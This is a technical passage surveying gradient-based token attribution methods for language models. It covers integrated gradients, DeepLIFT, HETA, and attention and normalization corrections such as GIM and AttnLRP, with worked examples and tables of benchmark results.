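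More generally, position affects sensitivity whatever the words are. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that under certain assumptions the output of an infinitely deep model depends only on the first token. The effect is less extreme in real models, where Herasimchyk and colleagues trace it to competing tendencies. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which gives the start of the text more influence as layers accumulate. The connections that carry each position's vector forward unchanged give the end more influence, as do the methods that models use to encode position. The result is often U-shaped, with the least influence in the middle. Their theory agreed closely with influence measured by gradients and by blanking out tokens, across 30 combinations of model and dataset, so the pattern is a property of the models and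 not just of differentiation. A high score for the first word of a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the word matters, unless the score is also higher than the first position usually gets in other texts.

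## Saturation, and averaging gradients along a path

Gradient norms and gradient × input both use the slope at the actual prompt, so they can miss an influence that appears only when an input changes by a large amount. The clearest case is saturation, in which the output no longer responds to small changes in an input, though a large change would alter it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

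$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ therefore equals $x$ for $x$ below 1 and stays at 1 for larger $x$, where its slope is 0. At $x = 2$ the gradient, which measures sensitivity, is 0, and so is gradient × input. Yet setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, a removal effect of 1.

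Saturation is one possible explanation for the film review result described earlier, where removing "I hate the movie" reversed the network's prediction even though the phrase's gradient scores were close to zero.

### Saturation in the softmax

The softmax at the end of a language model can saturate too. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_i}{\partial z_i} = 1 - p_i,$$

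which is only 0.01 when the model gives the token a probability of 0.99. The derivative of the logit with respect to itself is always 1. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 4.6 and its only competitor has a logit of 0, which gives "Paris" a probability of 99 percent. If removing "France" lowers the logit of "Paris" by 5, the gradient of the log-probability predicts a fall of about 0.05. The actual fall is about 0.90, because the probability drops to 40 percent.

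Saturation does not change the ranking of the input tokens within a single prediction. The direction for the log-probability, $w_i - \sum_j p_j w_j$, equals $1 - p_i$ times the difference between the row for token $i$ and the weighted average of its competitors' rows. A probability close to 1 therefore shrinks every input token's score by the same factor. This is a problem when you compare scores between predictions or add them up over the words of an answer, because words with a probability close to 1 contribute almost nothing to the sum.

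Explaining the logit avoids the softmax's saturation. It doesn't help with flat regions inside the network, including those in the attention layers.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues address saturation by adding up gradients on the way to the input. They choose a baseline input $x'$ and move from it to the actual input $x$ in a straight line, $x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$, as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output $F$ changes along this line at the rate

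$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives the total change, $F(x) - F(x')$. Each term on the right belongs to one input number, so integrating the terms separately divides the total into shares:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In a language model, $i$ indexes every entry of every token embedding, and a token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding's $d$ entries. The scores satisfy completeness by construction.

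With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the one-input network's gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

A real network's integral has no such simple solution, so software replaces it with an average over $m$ points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}.$$

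With five steps, the points in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at two of them, which gives an estimate of 0.8. Fifty steps give 0.96. With a single step and a baseline of zero, the formula reduces to gradient × input.

Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5 percent of $F(x) - F(x')$, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was so nonlinear. They advise checking the sum and adding steps if it is too far from $F(x) - F(x')$. This check detects numerical error, but passing it doesn't show that the total is divided sensibly among the tokens.

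### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to choose a method by its mathematical properties because every experiment they could think of left it unclear whether a strange result came from the attribution method, the model, or the unnatural inputs used in the test. Integrated gradients has the following properties, which they call axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
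| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores |
| Completeness | Scores add up to the output minus the baseline output |
| Dummy | A feature that the function doesn't depend on gets zero |
| Linearity | Scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores |
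| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features with equal values, in both input and baseline, get equal scores |

The gradient fails the sensitivity axiom in the one-input example. Integrated gradients satisfies it because completeness implies sensitivity. If only one feature differs from the baseline, completeness requires the method to attribute the whole change in output to that feature.

A curved path can also satisfy most of these axioms. Take $F = x_1 x_2$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(2, 3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 6. The straight path attributes 3 to each feature. If the path raises $x_1$ to 2 before raising $x_2$, the output stays at 0 during the first leg and rises to 6 during the second, so $x_2$ gets all 6. Both attributions sum to 6, as completeness requires. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight path because it is the simplest and because, they argue,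 it is the only single path that always preserves symmetry.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients. It gives four sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. One set combines linearity, completeness and dummy with a stronger axiom, symmetric monotonicity. These results strengthen the mathematical case for integrated gradients, but the case still depends on wanting an attribution method to satisfy those particular axioms.

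Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where they concede that choosing between the results of integrated gradients and Shapley values is somewhat subjective. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value along the entire path. Shapley values give ½ to each feature, because either one adds 0 without the other and 1 with it.

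### DeepLIFT

The other early remedy, DeepLIFT, uses one large step instead of many small ones. Introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), it compares the network's activations on the actual input with those on a reference input, which serves as the baseline. It then propagates contributions backwards through the layers in a single pass. As *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input, where backpropagation would multiply by the unit's slope.

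In the one-input network, the ReLU's input falls from 1 at the reference to −1 at $x = 2$, and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the change in output to the change in input is ½, whereas the ReLU's slope at $x = 2$ is 0. The minus signs before and inside the ReLU cancel, so multiplying ½ by the change of 2 in $x$ gives 1, the same answer as integrated gradients. DeepLIFT's scores are also complete, a property that *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) calls summation-to-delta.

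But DeepLIFT breaks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ always give the same output. At the input $(3, 1)$ with a reference of $(0, 0)$, the Rescale rule gives the features 1.5 and −0.5 in $f$, but 2 and −1 in $g$. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Whether the Rescale rule's difference between $f$ and $g$ is a fault depends on what you want to explain. A score for how the output depends on the input shouldn't change when only the network's internal structure does.

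### Text has no neutral baseline

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline, which is a valid input that contains no objects. For text they use the zero vector, which they admit isn't a valid input. They argue that training tends to give less important words embeddings with smaller norms, so a word with no importance would have an embedding of zero.

Other researchers have chosen different baselines. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four options for the text encoder RoBERTa: zeros, the padding token, the mask token and the average of all embeddings. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts inside language models, uses the embedding of a single space. It applies integrated gradients to vectors inside the model and sums absolute values, so the scores lose their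 sign and no longer satisfy completeness. These results are hard to compare with scores computed at the input with a zero baseline.

The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking of the tokens. Suppose the output is again $x_1 x_2$ and the input is $(2, 3)$, where each number stands for one token's embedding, so the output is 6. If the baseline is 1 for both tokens, the output there is 1, and integrated gradients divides the difference of 5 into 2 for the first token and 3 for the second. If the baseline is −1 for both tokens, the output there is also 1 and the difference is still 5, but the first token gets 3 and the second gets 2.

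A token that is identical to its baseline always scores zero, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every entry. If the baseline is a space, every standalone space token in the prompt scores zero. This might be harmless in an essay but not in Python code, where indentation changes what a program does.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output itself. That works for the probability of one word in a large vocabulary. But a logit of zero has no special meaning, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A difference of zero between two logits is more useful, because it means the model assigns the two words equal probability.

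*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses such a logit difference. The study asked Phi-3 decoder models to classify texts as coming from an "Evaluation" or a "Deployment", and applied integrated gradients with a zero baseline and 50 steps. It also set the gradients of the surrounding instructions to zero, so that only words in the text received scores. Those scores generally no longer add up to the change in the logit difference, because part of that change came from the instructions. Keeping the instructions the same in the baseline and the input would have preserved completeness for the text. Sundararajan and colleagues did something like this in their translation example, where they blanked out every token in the baseline except the start and end markers.

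The mask token is a more natural baseline for models trained to fill in masked words, such as BERT, because its embedding represents a missing word. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) recommends it for this reason. Standard decoder models have no equivalent. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that such models did not learn to interpret either zeros or padding tokens as absent information. The paper uses a diffusion language model, which learns to restore masked tokens at every position, so the mask is a familiar input. It also claims that the model was trained on every state along the path from the mask to the word. This seems too strong, since training replaces whole tokens with masks and doesn't present mixtures of the two.

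You could average the scores over many baselines instead of having to justify a single one. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several such methods, including Expected Gradients, which usually draws its baselines from the training data. Averaging makes the scores less dependent on any one baseline, but they then measure what contributes to the difference between the output for this prompt and the average output over the baseline texts.

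### The path between words

Even with a sensible baseline, the straight path passes through vectors that don't belong to any word. The point halfway between "good" and a padding token is unlike any input the model saw in training, but integrated gradients gives the gradient there the same weight as any other on the path. This could be one reason the method did worse than simpler gradient scores on several models in the removal test by Liu and colleagues, though their experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

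Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. Starting from the word's embedding, their algorithm chooses the next word, called the anchor, from its nearest neighbours. Each entry of the vector can only move towards the baseline, so the algorithm adjusts any entry of the anchor that breaks this rule, adds the adjusted vector to the path, and repeats the search from the anchor. The "greedy" version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment.

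They tested the method on three BERT-type models that classify the sentiment of reviews. The table gives each method's comprehensiveness (higher is better), with the top 20 percent of words as the rationale. SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes are collections of film reviews.

| Dataset | Model | Gradient × input | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | Discretized, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | DistilBERT | 0.112 | 0.053 | 0.248 | 0.310 |
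| SST2 | RoBERTa | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.222 | 0.218 |
| SST2 | BERT | 0.168 | 0.063 | 0.237 | 0.292 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | 0.081 | −0.009 | 0.182 | 0.319 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.226 | 0.198 |
| IMDB | BERT | 0.102 | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.221 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.208 | 0.257 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | 0.054 | 0.050 | 0.149 | 0.148 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.204 | 0.096 | 0.203 | 0.267 |

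Averaging gradients along a path helps here, since integrated gradients beats gradient × input in eight of the nine settings and almost ties in the other. DeepLIFT comes last every time. The discretized path improves on the straight one for DistilBERT and BERT, but not for RoBERTa. Sanyal and Ren overstate their results when they report that their method wins in eight of nine settings on all their measures. On sufficiency, gradient × input beats both versions of their method for BERT on all three datasets.

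It is also unclear why the method sometimes helps. Sanyal and Ren measure how far the points on the path are from the nearest real word. On SST2 with DistilBERT, this distance falls from 0.344 for the straight path to 0.229 for the greedy one, so the points are still not words. Across the nine settings, the correlation between this distance and one of the removal measures averages 0.32 and ranges from −0.68 to 1.00. The choice of word seems to matter less than being near one, since choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary also beat integrated gradients on that removal measure, and captured about 90 percent of the best version's advantage for DistilBERT on IMDB.

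The discretized path also makes the numerical check harder, because extra steps lengthen the path and increase the error in the sum of the scores, whereas on a straight path they reduce it. Sanyal and Ren insert midpoints between successive points, which reduced the error from 4.9 to 1.9 percent in one experiment but reintroduces points that the search for nearby words didn't choose. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) tests another path close to real words on sentiment classification and question answering, and reports better results than earlier methods on almost all of its removal measures.

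*Sequential Integrated Gradients* argues that replacing all the words with their neighbours at once can produce a sentence with a different meaning. It instead moves one word at a time from the mask to its actual embedding while the rest of the sentence stays fixed. By completeness, the entries of a word's score, before any rescaling, add up to the change in output from masking that word alone. Two forward passes measure this change exactly, without gradients, so the path adds no information if you only need one number per word.

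### Flat stretches of the path

Averaging gradients along the path includes both the steep part and the flat part. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, examined how much each part contributes in three image classifiers. They split the path at the point where the output has made 90 percent of its total change. In Inception-v3, this point was on average 28 percent of the way from the baseline to the image, so most of the path was saturated.

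The saturated part can change the scores a lot, even though it accounts for only 10 percent of the change in output. Completeness limits the sum of its scores to this 10 percent, but large positive and negative scores can cancel. Suppose two features receive 6 and 3 from the steep part of the path, then 8 and −7 from the saturated part. The saturated part changes the output by only 1, yet the final scores are 14 and −4, so the second feature now appears to count against the prediction, although its score from the steep part was positive.

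Miglani and colleagues found that the saturated part dominated. The table compares it with the steep part in each network. The last two columns show faithfulness, where higher values are better. To measure it, pixels are removed from most to least important and then in the reverse order, and the score is the area between the two output curves.

| Network | Share of path before 90% of the change | Size of saturated part's scores ÷ size of steep part's | Faithfulness, steep part only | Faithfulness, full path |
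|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.284 | 0.249 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.171 | 0.146 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.142 | 0.128 |

Dropping the saturated part improved faithfulness in all three networks, by 11 to 17 percent, and made the scores more stable under small disturbances to the image. The shortened version, Split IG, still accounts for 90 percent of the change in output. The experiments used only image classifiers, so they don't show how much of the path is flat in a language model. Miglani and colleagues advise plotting the output along the path before trusting the scores, which you can also do with a prompt.

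Explaining a probability instead of a logit doesn't reliably solve the problem. If we ignore the terms for competing classes, the probability's gradient is the target logit's gradient multiplied by $p(1 - p)$. This factor suppresses gradients on the flat part of the path if $p$ is close to 1 there, but not if the output levels off at a more moderate probability.

Later methods choose where to take the gradients. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates on the part of the path where the output changes fastest. In one example, the gradient 2 percent of the way along the path gave an explanation the paper calls excellent, though judging an explanation by how convincing it looks tests its plausibility. *IG2* (2024) uses gradients to construct both the path and the baseline. For the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, a straight path on which $x_2$ is always smaller gives $x_2$ a score of zero,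 whereas IG2 starts from $(0, 1)$ and gives $x_2$ some credit. Because the baselines also differ, the two scores explain different changes in the output.

### Second derivatives

Another approach stays at the actual input and measures curvature as well as slope. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* combines second derivatives with two other measures of influence, designed for decoder models. The score of token $i$ for a target word is

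$$A_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i),$$

where the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5 in the main experiments.

The factor $M_i$ is an attention-based gate. It is computed by tracing the attention weights from token $i$ through the layers to the position that predicts the target, and multiplying them by the size of the vectors passed along. The gates of all the tokens sum to one. The term $I_i$ is a perturbation measure, the KL divergence between the original next-word distribution and the one produced when the token's embedding is masked. Masking requires a replacement vector, such as zeros or an average embedding, so this term also has the problem of choosing a baseline.

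The curvature term $S_i$ uses the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to every entry of every embedding. For a prompt of 512 tokens with 4,096 entries each, this matrix would have more than four trillion entries. HETA avoids building it by computing Hessian-vector products. For a fixed vector $r$,

$$H r = \nabla\big(\nabla \log p \cdot r\big),$$

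so software can compute the gradient, take its dot product with $r$, and differentiate the resulting number again. HETA fills the part of $r$ that belongs to token $i$ with random signs, +1 or −1, and sets the rest to zero. It adds up the absolute values of the result at token $i$ and averages over several random vectors.

This estimate differs from the quantity in the paper's theory, which is the sum of the absolute values of the Hessian entries. If one row of the Hessian is $(1, 1)$, the random products are 2, 0, 0 and −2, with an average absolute value of 1, while the absolute entries add up to 2. The estimate also leaves out the entries that link token $i$ to other tokens, which the theory includes, so it can't capture interactions between tokens. Those interactions are one of the paper's reasons for using second derivatives.

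Curvature doesn't generally solve saturation either. On a completely flat stretch, the first and second derivatives are both zero, as in the paper's own example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at the input $(0, 0)$. The paper also cites the smooth function $\log(1 + e^z)$, whose slope becomes very small when $z$ is very negative. But its curvature becomes equally small, and at $z = -5$ both are about 0.007. At a softmax probability of 0.99, the log-probability's slope in its own logit is 0.01, and its second derivative is −0.0099. Second derivatives help at a minimum or maximum where the slope is zero but the surface is curved, as with the KL divergence in the Fisher Scope. On a plateau, HETA has to rely on its masking term.

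HETA's reported advantage over other methods depends heavily on the measure used to evaluate it. One comparison used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and LongRA, which tests whether a model connects words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo" across distracting sentences. On Soft-NC, which alters the input according to the attribution scores and records how far the output distribution shifts, HETA scored 10.3, integrated gradients 1.87 and the best competing method 2.05. A standard deletion test gave much smaller differences, with an AOPC of 0.60 for HETA, 0.52 for integrated gradients and 0.59 for the best competitor. The difference between HETA and that competitor is within the variation that the paper reports between runs.

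The paper's Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA) scores are not usable as they stand. The test joins a passage from a story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. It scales a method's scores to add up to one, then subtracts the total for the story from the total for the relevant science tokens. Since HETA's scores are never negative, its DSA score can't exceed 1. The paper reports values from 4.25 to 5.10 for it, so either the definition or the numbers must be wrong.

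Even a correctly computed DSA would measure agreement with annotated evidence, and therefore plausibility rather than influence. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the tokens needed to answer each question, and human annotators checked a sample of 200 examples.

The reported running time raises another doubt, because it seems too short for the published algorithm. HETA took 455 seconds for 1,000 examples of 512 tokens with GPT-J, or less than half a second each. The published algorithm masks every context token in turn, which would take 511 forward passes per example, or roughly $3 \times 10^{15}$ arithmetic operations. The NVIDIA A100 used in the experiments would need about ten seconds for these at its theoretical peak, before computing any second derivatives. Perhaps the implementation reuses earlier computations or masks only some of the tokens.

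The paper's ablations suggest, if the numbers are right, that the second derivatives (the Hessian) that give HETA its name contribute less to its performance than either of its other two parts. In one test, the researchers replaced the answer in the text with a plausible alternative and deleted tokens in order of their scores. The full method scored 0.63, compared with 0.53 without the Hessian, 0.49 without rerunning the model with a token masked, and 0.45 without the attention gate.

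## Cancelling gradients in attention, and backward passes that correct for them

Integrated gradients and HETA use exact derivatives, but take them at more points or to second order. Other methods change backpropagation itself. They need only one backward pass, and at certain operations they replace the true derivative with a number meant to be a better guide to importance. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) identify three such operations in the transformer, the type of network behind most language models: the softmax inside attention, layer normalization, and the multiplication of two quantities that both depend on the input. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass at all three. They designed it mainly to find important components inside a model, but it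 also scores input tokens.

### Attention self-repair

At each position in the text, an attention head computes an attention score $a_k$ for every position $k$ it can attend to. The score is the dot product of the current position's query vector and position $k$'s key vector. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights $s_k$, and the head outputs the weighted sum $\sum_k s_k V_k$, where the value vector $V_k$ holds the information from position $k$. A token can therefore affect the head's output through its value, which the head copies, or through queries and keys, which determine where the head copies from. The gradient through queries and keys passes through the softmax, where it can cancel.

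Let $z$ be the logit to explain, and let $g_k = \partial z / \partial s_k$ be its gradient with respect to each attention weight. Raising the score $a_j$ raises the weight $s_j$ at the rate $s_j(1 - s_j)$ and lowers every other weight $s_k$ at the rate $s_j s_k$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j(1 - s_j)\,g_j - \sum_{k \neq j} s_j s_k\, g_k = s_j \sum_k s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

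The last step holds because the other weights add up to $1 - s_j$. The final sum equals $g_j$ minus the weighted average of all the $g_k$, so an attention score has zero gradient when its position is exactly as useful as the average position, however useful that is.

In an example from Edin and colleagues, a head has weights of [0.5, 0.5, 0] and values of [1, 1, 0]. If $z$ is simply the head's output, then $g_k = V_k$ and the output is 1. The gradient of the first score is

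$$0.5 \times \big[\,0.5 \times (1 - 1) + 0 \times (1 - 0)\,\big] = 0,$$

even though the gradient with respect to the first weight is 1. Removing the first score moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing both scores moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They compare it to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would kill him. If you stop one soldier at a time, neither seems to be responsible.

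Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so in practice the gradients shrink but don't reach zero. With weights of [0.495, 0.495, 0.01], the gradient with respect to the first score is $0.495 \times 0.01$, or about 0.005. This is a kind of saturation, but it doesn't require any single weight to be close to 1.

To test whether self-repair happens in real models, Edin and colleagues looked at the sets of attention weights that included at least one of the most important 1 percent, measured by $g_j s_j$. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal $g_k$. Every input contained such cases, with averages from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, removing the two largest scores together in these cases consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. This is good evidence that self-repair exists, but weaker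 evidence of how common it is. The count depends on the thresholds, and a prompt has one set of attention weights for every position in every head, so 1,200 cases may be a small fraction of the total.

GIM recomputes the attention weights for the backward pass after dividing every score by a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more even. In the example, they become roughly [0.467, 0.467, 0.066]. Leaving aside a constant factor, the gradient rises from 0.005 to 0.031. The forward pass keeps the original weights, so the model's prediction doesn't change.

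Edin and colleagues describe this as approximating the effect of changing several scores at once, but the size of the changes matters too. For very small changes, the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, so lowering both scores slightly would do almost nothing. The output falls only when both scores drop a long way. Halving the scores gives the slope of the softmax midway between equal scores and the actual ones, which resembles integrated gradients with a single step in the middle of the path. Edin and colleagues chose the technique by experiment, and on LLaMA-3.2 1B it came closer than the ordinary gradient to the effect of removing the two largest scores together.

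### Layer normalization

Layer normalization divides each position's vector by a factor $\sigma$ computed from the vector's entries. That vector is a sum of contributions from many parts of the model. When one contribution shrinks, $\sigma$ shrinks too, so all the other contributions grow. Edin and colleagues credit Rushing and Nanda with identifying this form of self-repair in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024).

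Suppose component A contributes $(3, 0)$ and component B contributes $(0, 4)$. Their sum, $(3, 4)$, has length 5. If normalization divides by the length, the result is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and a logit that adds the two entries is 1.4. Without A, the vector $(0, 4)$ becomes $(0, 1)$ and the logit is 1. Removing A therefore lowers the logit by 0.4 rather than 0.6, because B's share grows from 0.8 to 1. Removing B also lowers the logit by 0.4.

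Gradient × input gives A a score of about 0.1 and B a score of about −0.1. The scores cancel because shrinking the whole vector slightly doesn't change its normalized version, so the slope in that direction is zero. GIM treats $\sigma$ as a constant in the backward pass, which gives A a score of 0.6 and B a score of 0.8. These scores add up to the logit of 1.4, but both are larger than the effect of removing either component. Freezing $\sigma$ measures what each component contributes before the others compensate, so it leaves out part of what happens when only one is removed.

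### Products counted twice

Attention scores are products of queries and keys, and both depend on the input. In an example from Edin and colleagues, the input is a single number, $X = 3$, the query is $4X = 12$ and the key is $5X = 15$. The attention score is $12 \times 15 = 180$, which falls to 0 if $X$ is set to 0. The gradient adds the effect of $X$ through the query to its effect through the key, giving $4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5 = 120$. Multiplying this gradient by the change of 3 in $X$ gives an estimate of 360, twice the true change.

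GIM corrects this by dividing the gradient by the number of factors, here two, which reduces 360 to the correct 180. It does this where queries multiply keys, where attention weights multiply values, and where the gates in the layers between attention blocks multiply the signals passing through them.

Halving the gradient is correct only when $X$ changes all the way to zero. If $X$ goes from 3 to 2, the product falls from 180 to 80, a change of 100. The ordinary gradient predicts 120, which is fairly close, while the halved gradient predicts 60. The error that Edin and colleagues call double counting comes from using the slope of a curve to predict a large change, so the ordinary gradient needs no correction for small changes.

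Queries and keys also usually come from different tokens. If the 12 comes from one token and the 15 from another, removing either token reduces the product to zero. The ordinary gradient × input score correctly gives the effect of removing each token as 180. Halving gives each 90, which divides the total fairly but understates the effect of removing only one. Edin and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem inside the model, where a component may contribute to the query but hardly at all to the key.

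### Relevance propagation

Two of the three corrections come from work on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that did well in the earlier test of deleting words from misclassified documents. LRP starts with the logit as the total relevance and passes it backwards through the layers. It is designed to keep the total the same at each step, a principle called conservation. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the sum. If two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to a unit whose relevance is 4, they receive 3 and 1.

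The standard rules work badly for some operations in transformers, so *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derived new ones. Its uniform rule divides the relevance of a product equally among its factors, and is the source of GIM's halving. Its normalization rule amounts to treating $\sigma$ as a constant, as *XAI for Transformers* (Ali and colleagues, 2022) had proposed. Without this rule, more than 99 percent of the relevance typically disappears at each normalization layer, through the same cancellation as in the example of A and B.

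For the softmax, AttnLRP gives each attention score the relevance

$$R_i = a_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big),$$

where $R'_j$ is the relevance that has reached attention weight $j$. This rule uses the ordinary softmax derivative and therefore does not correct self-repair. With weights of [0.5, 0.5, 0] and values of [1, 1, 0], the first two attention weights have equal relevance, and the bracket is zero for both. Achtibat and colleagues let some relevance disappear here because the softmax would spread its weights evenly even if every score were zero, so its output isn't entirely due to its inputs. Forcing it to pass on all the relevance can go badly wrong. In an example about the history of climbing Mount Everest, two older rules produced scores as large as $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

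The methods are similar despite their different names. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists several LRP rules as small edits to ordinary backpropagation code. To apply the normalization rule, you treat $\sigma$ as a constant when computing gradients. To halve the gradient of a product, you replace the product with half of itself plus half of a copy held constant, which leaves its value unchanged. GIM can be seen as AttnLRP with a softmax temperature and without AttnLRP's special rule for activation functions.

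Rules that treat each operation separately can give scores that depend on how the network is written. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. Equal splitting gives the factors scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as $2 \times (3 \times 4)$. AttnLRP therefore violates implementation invariance, as DeepLIFT does. GIM also halves the gradient at each product, so it has the same problem. The paper also measures the effect in a small trained image classifier that has attention but no softmax, so its matrices can be multiplied in either order without changing the output. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 1.00 for integrated gradients.

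### Results on removal tests

Achtibat and colleagues compared methods on LLaMa 2-7b with the two-order removal test that Miglani and colleagues used for images, in which higher scores are better. On film reviews, AttnLRP scored 2.50, integrated gradients 1.23 and gradient × input 0.12. When the model predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles, the same methods scored 10.93, 4.05 and 0.18. CP-LRP, the method of Ali and colleagues, treats the attention weights as constants, so tokens get credit only through their value vectors. It scored 1.72 on film reviews and 7.85 on Wikipedia.

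Edin and colleagues ran a larger comparison with seven instruction-tuned models and six datasets. The datasets cover questions about Wikipedia articles, fact-checking (two datasets), hate speech, and the sentiment of film reviews and Twitter posts. For GIM, the score of a token with embedding $x_i$ is

$$(x_i - \tilde{x}) \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i},$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the embedding of a space and the gradient comes from the corrected backward pass. Comprehensiveness here is the average fall in the output, as a fraction of its original value, as spaces replace the tokens one after another from the highest-scored down. Sufficiency is the same average starting from the lowest-scored token, so lower is better. Each cell in the table gives comprehensiveness and then sufficiency, averaged over the six datasets.

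| Model | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.14 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.34 / 0.45 | – | 0.56 / 0.13 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.08 / 0.42 | 0.32 / 0.22 | 0.23 / 0.41 | – | 0.42 / 0.11 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.35 / 0.62 | 0.32 / 0.52 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.31 | 0.68 / 0.26 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.48 / 0.61 | 0.73 / 0.39 | 0.73 / 0.36 |
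| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.41 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.59 | 0.46 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.41 / 0.62 | 0.07 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.27 | 0.70 / 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.73 | 0.68 / 0.51 | 0.69 / 0.40 |

GIM and AttnLRP perform much better than the older methods on most models. The exception is Gemma-2 2B, where integrated gradients matches GIM on comprehensiveness and no AttnLRP implementation was available. GIM and AttnLRP differ little on comprehensiveness. GIM does better in 17 of the 30 comparisons, AttnLRP does better in nine, and four are ties. GIM has a clearer lead on sufficiency, where it does better in 21 comparisons and AttnLRP in five.

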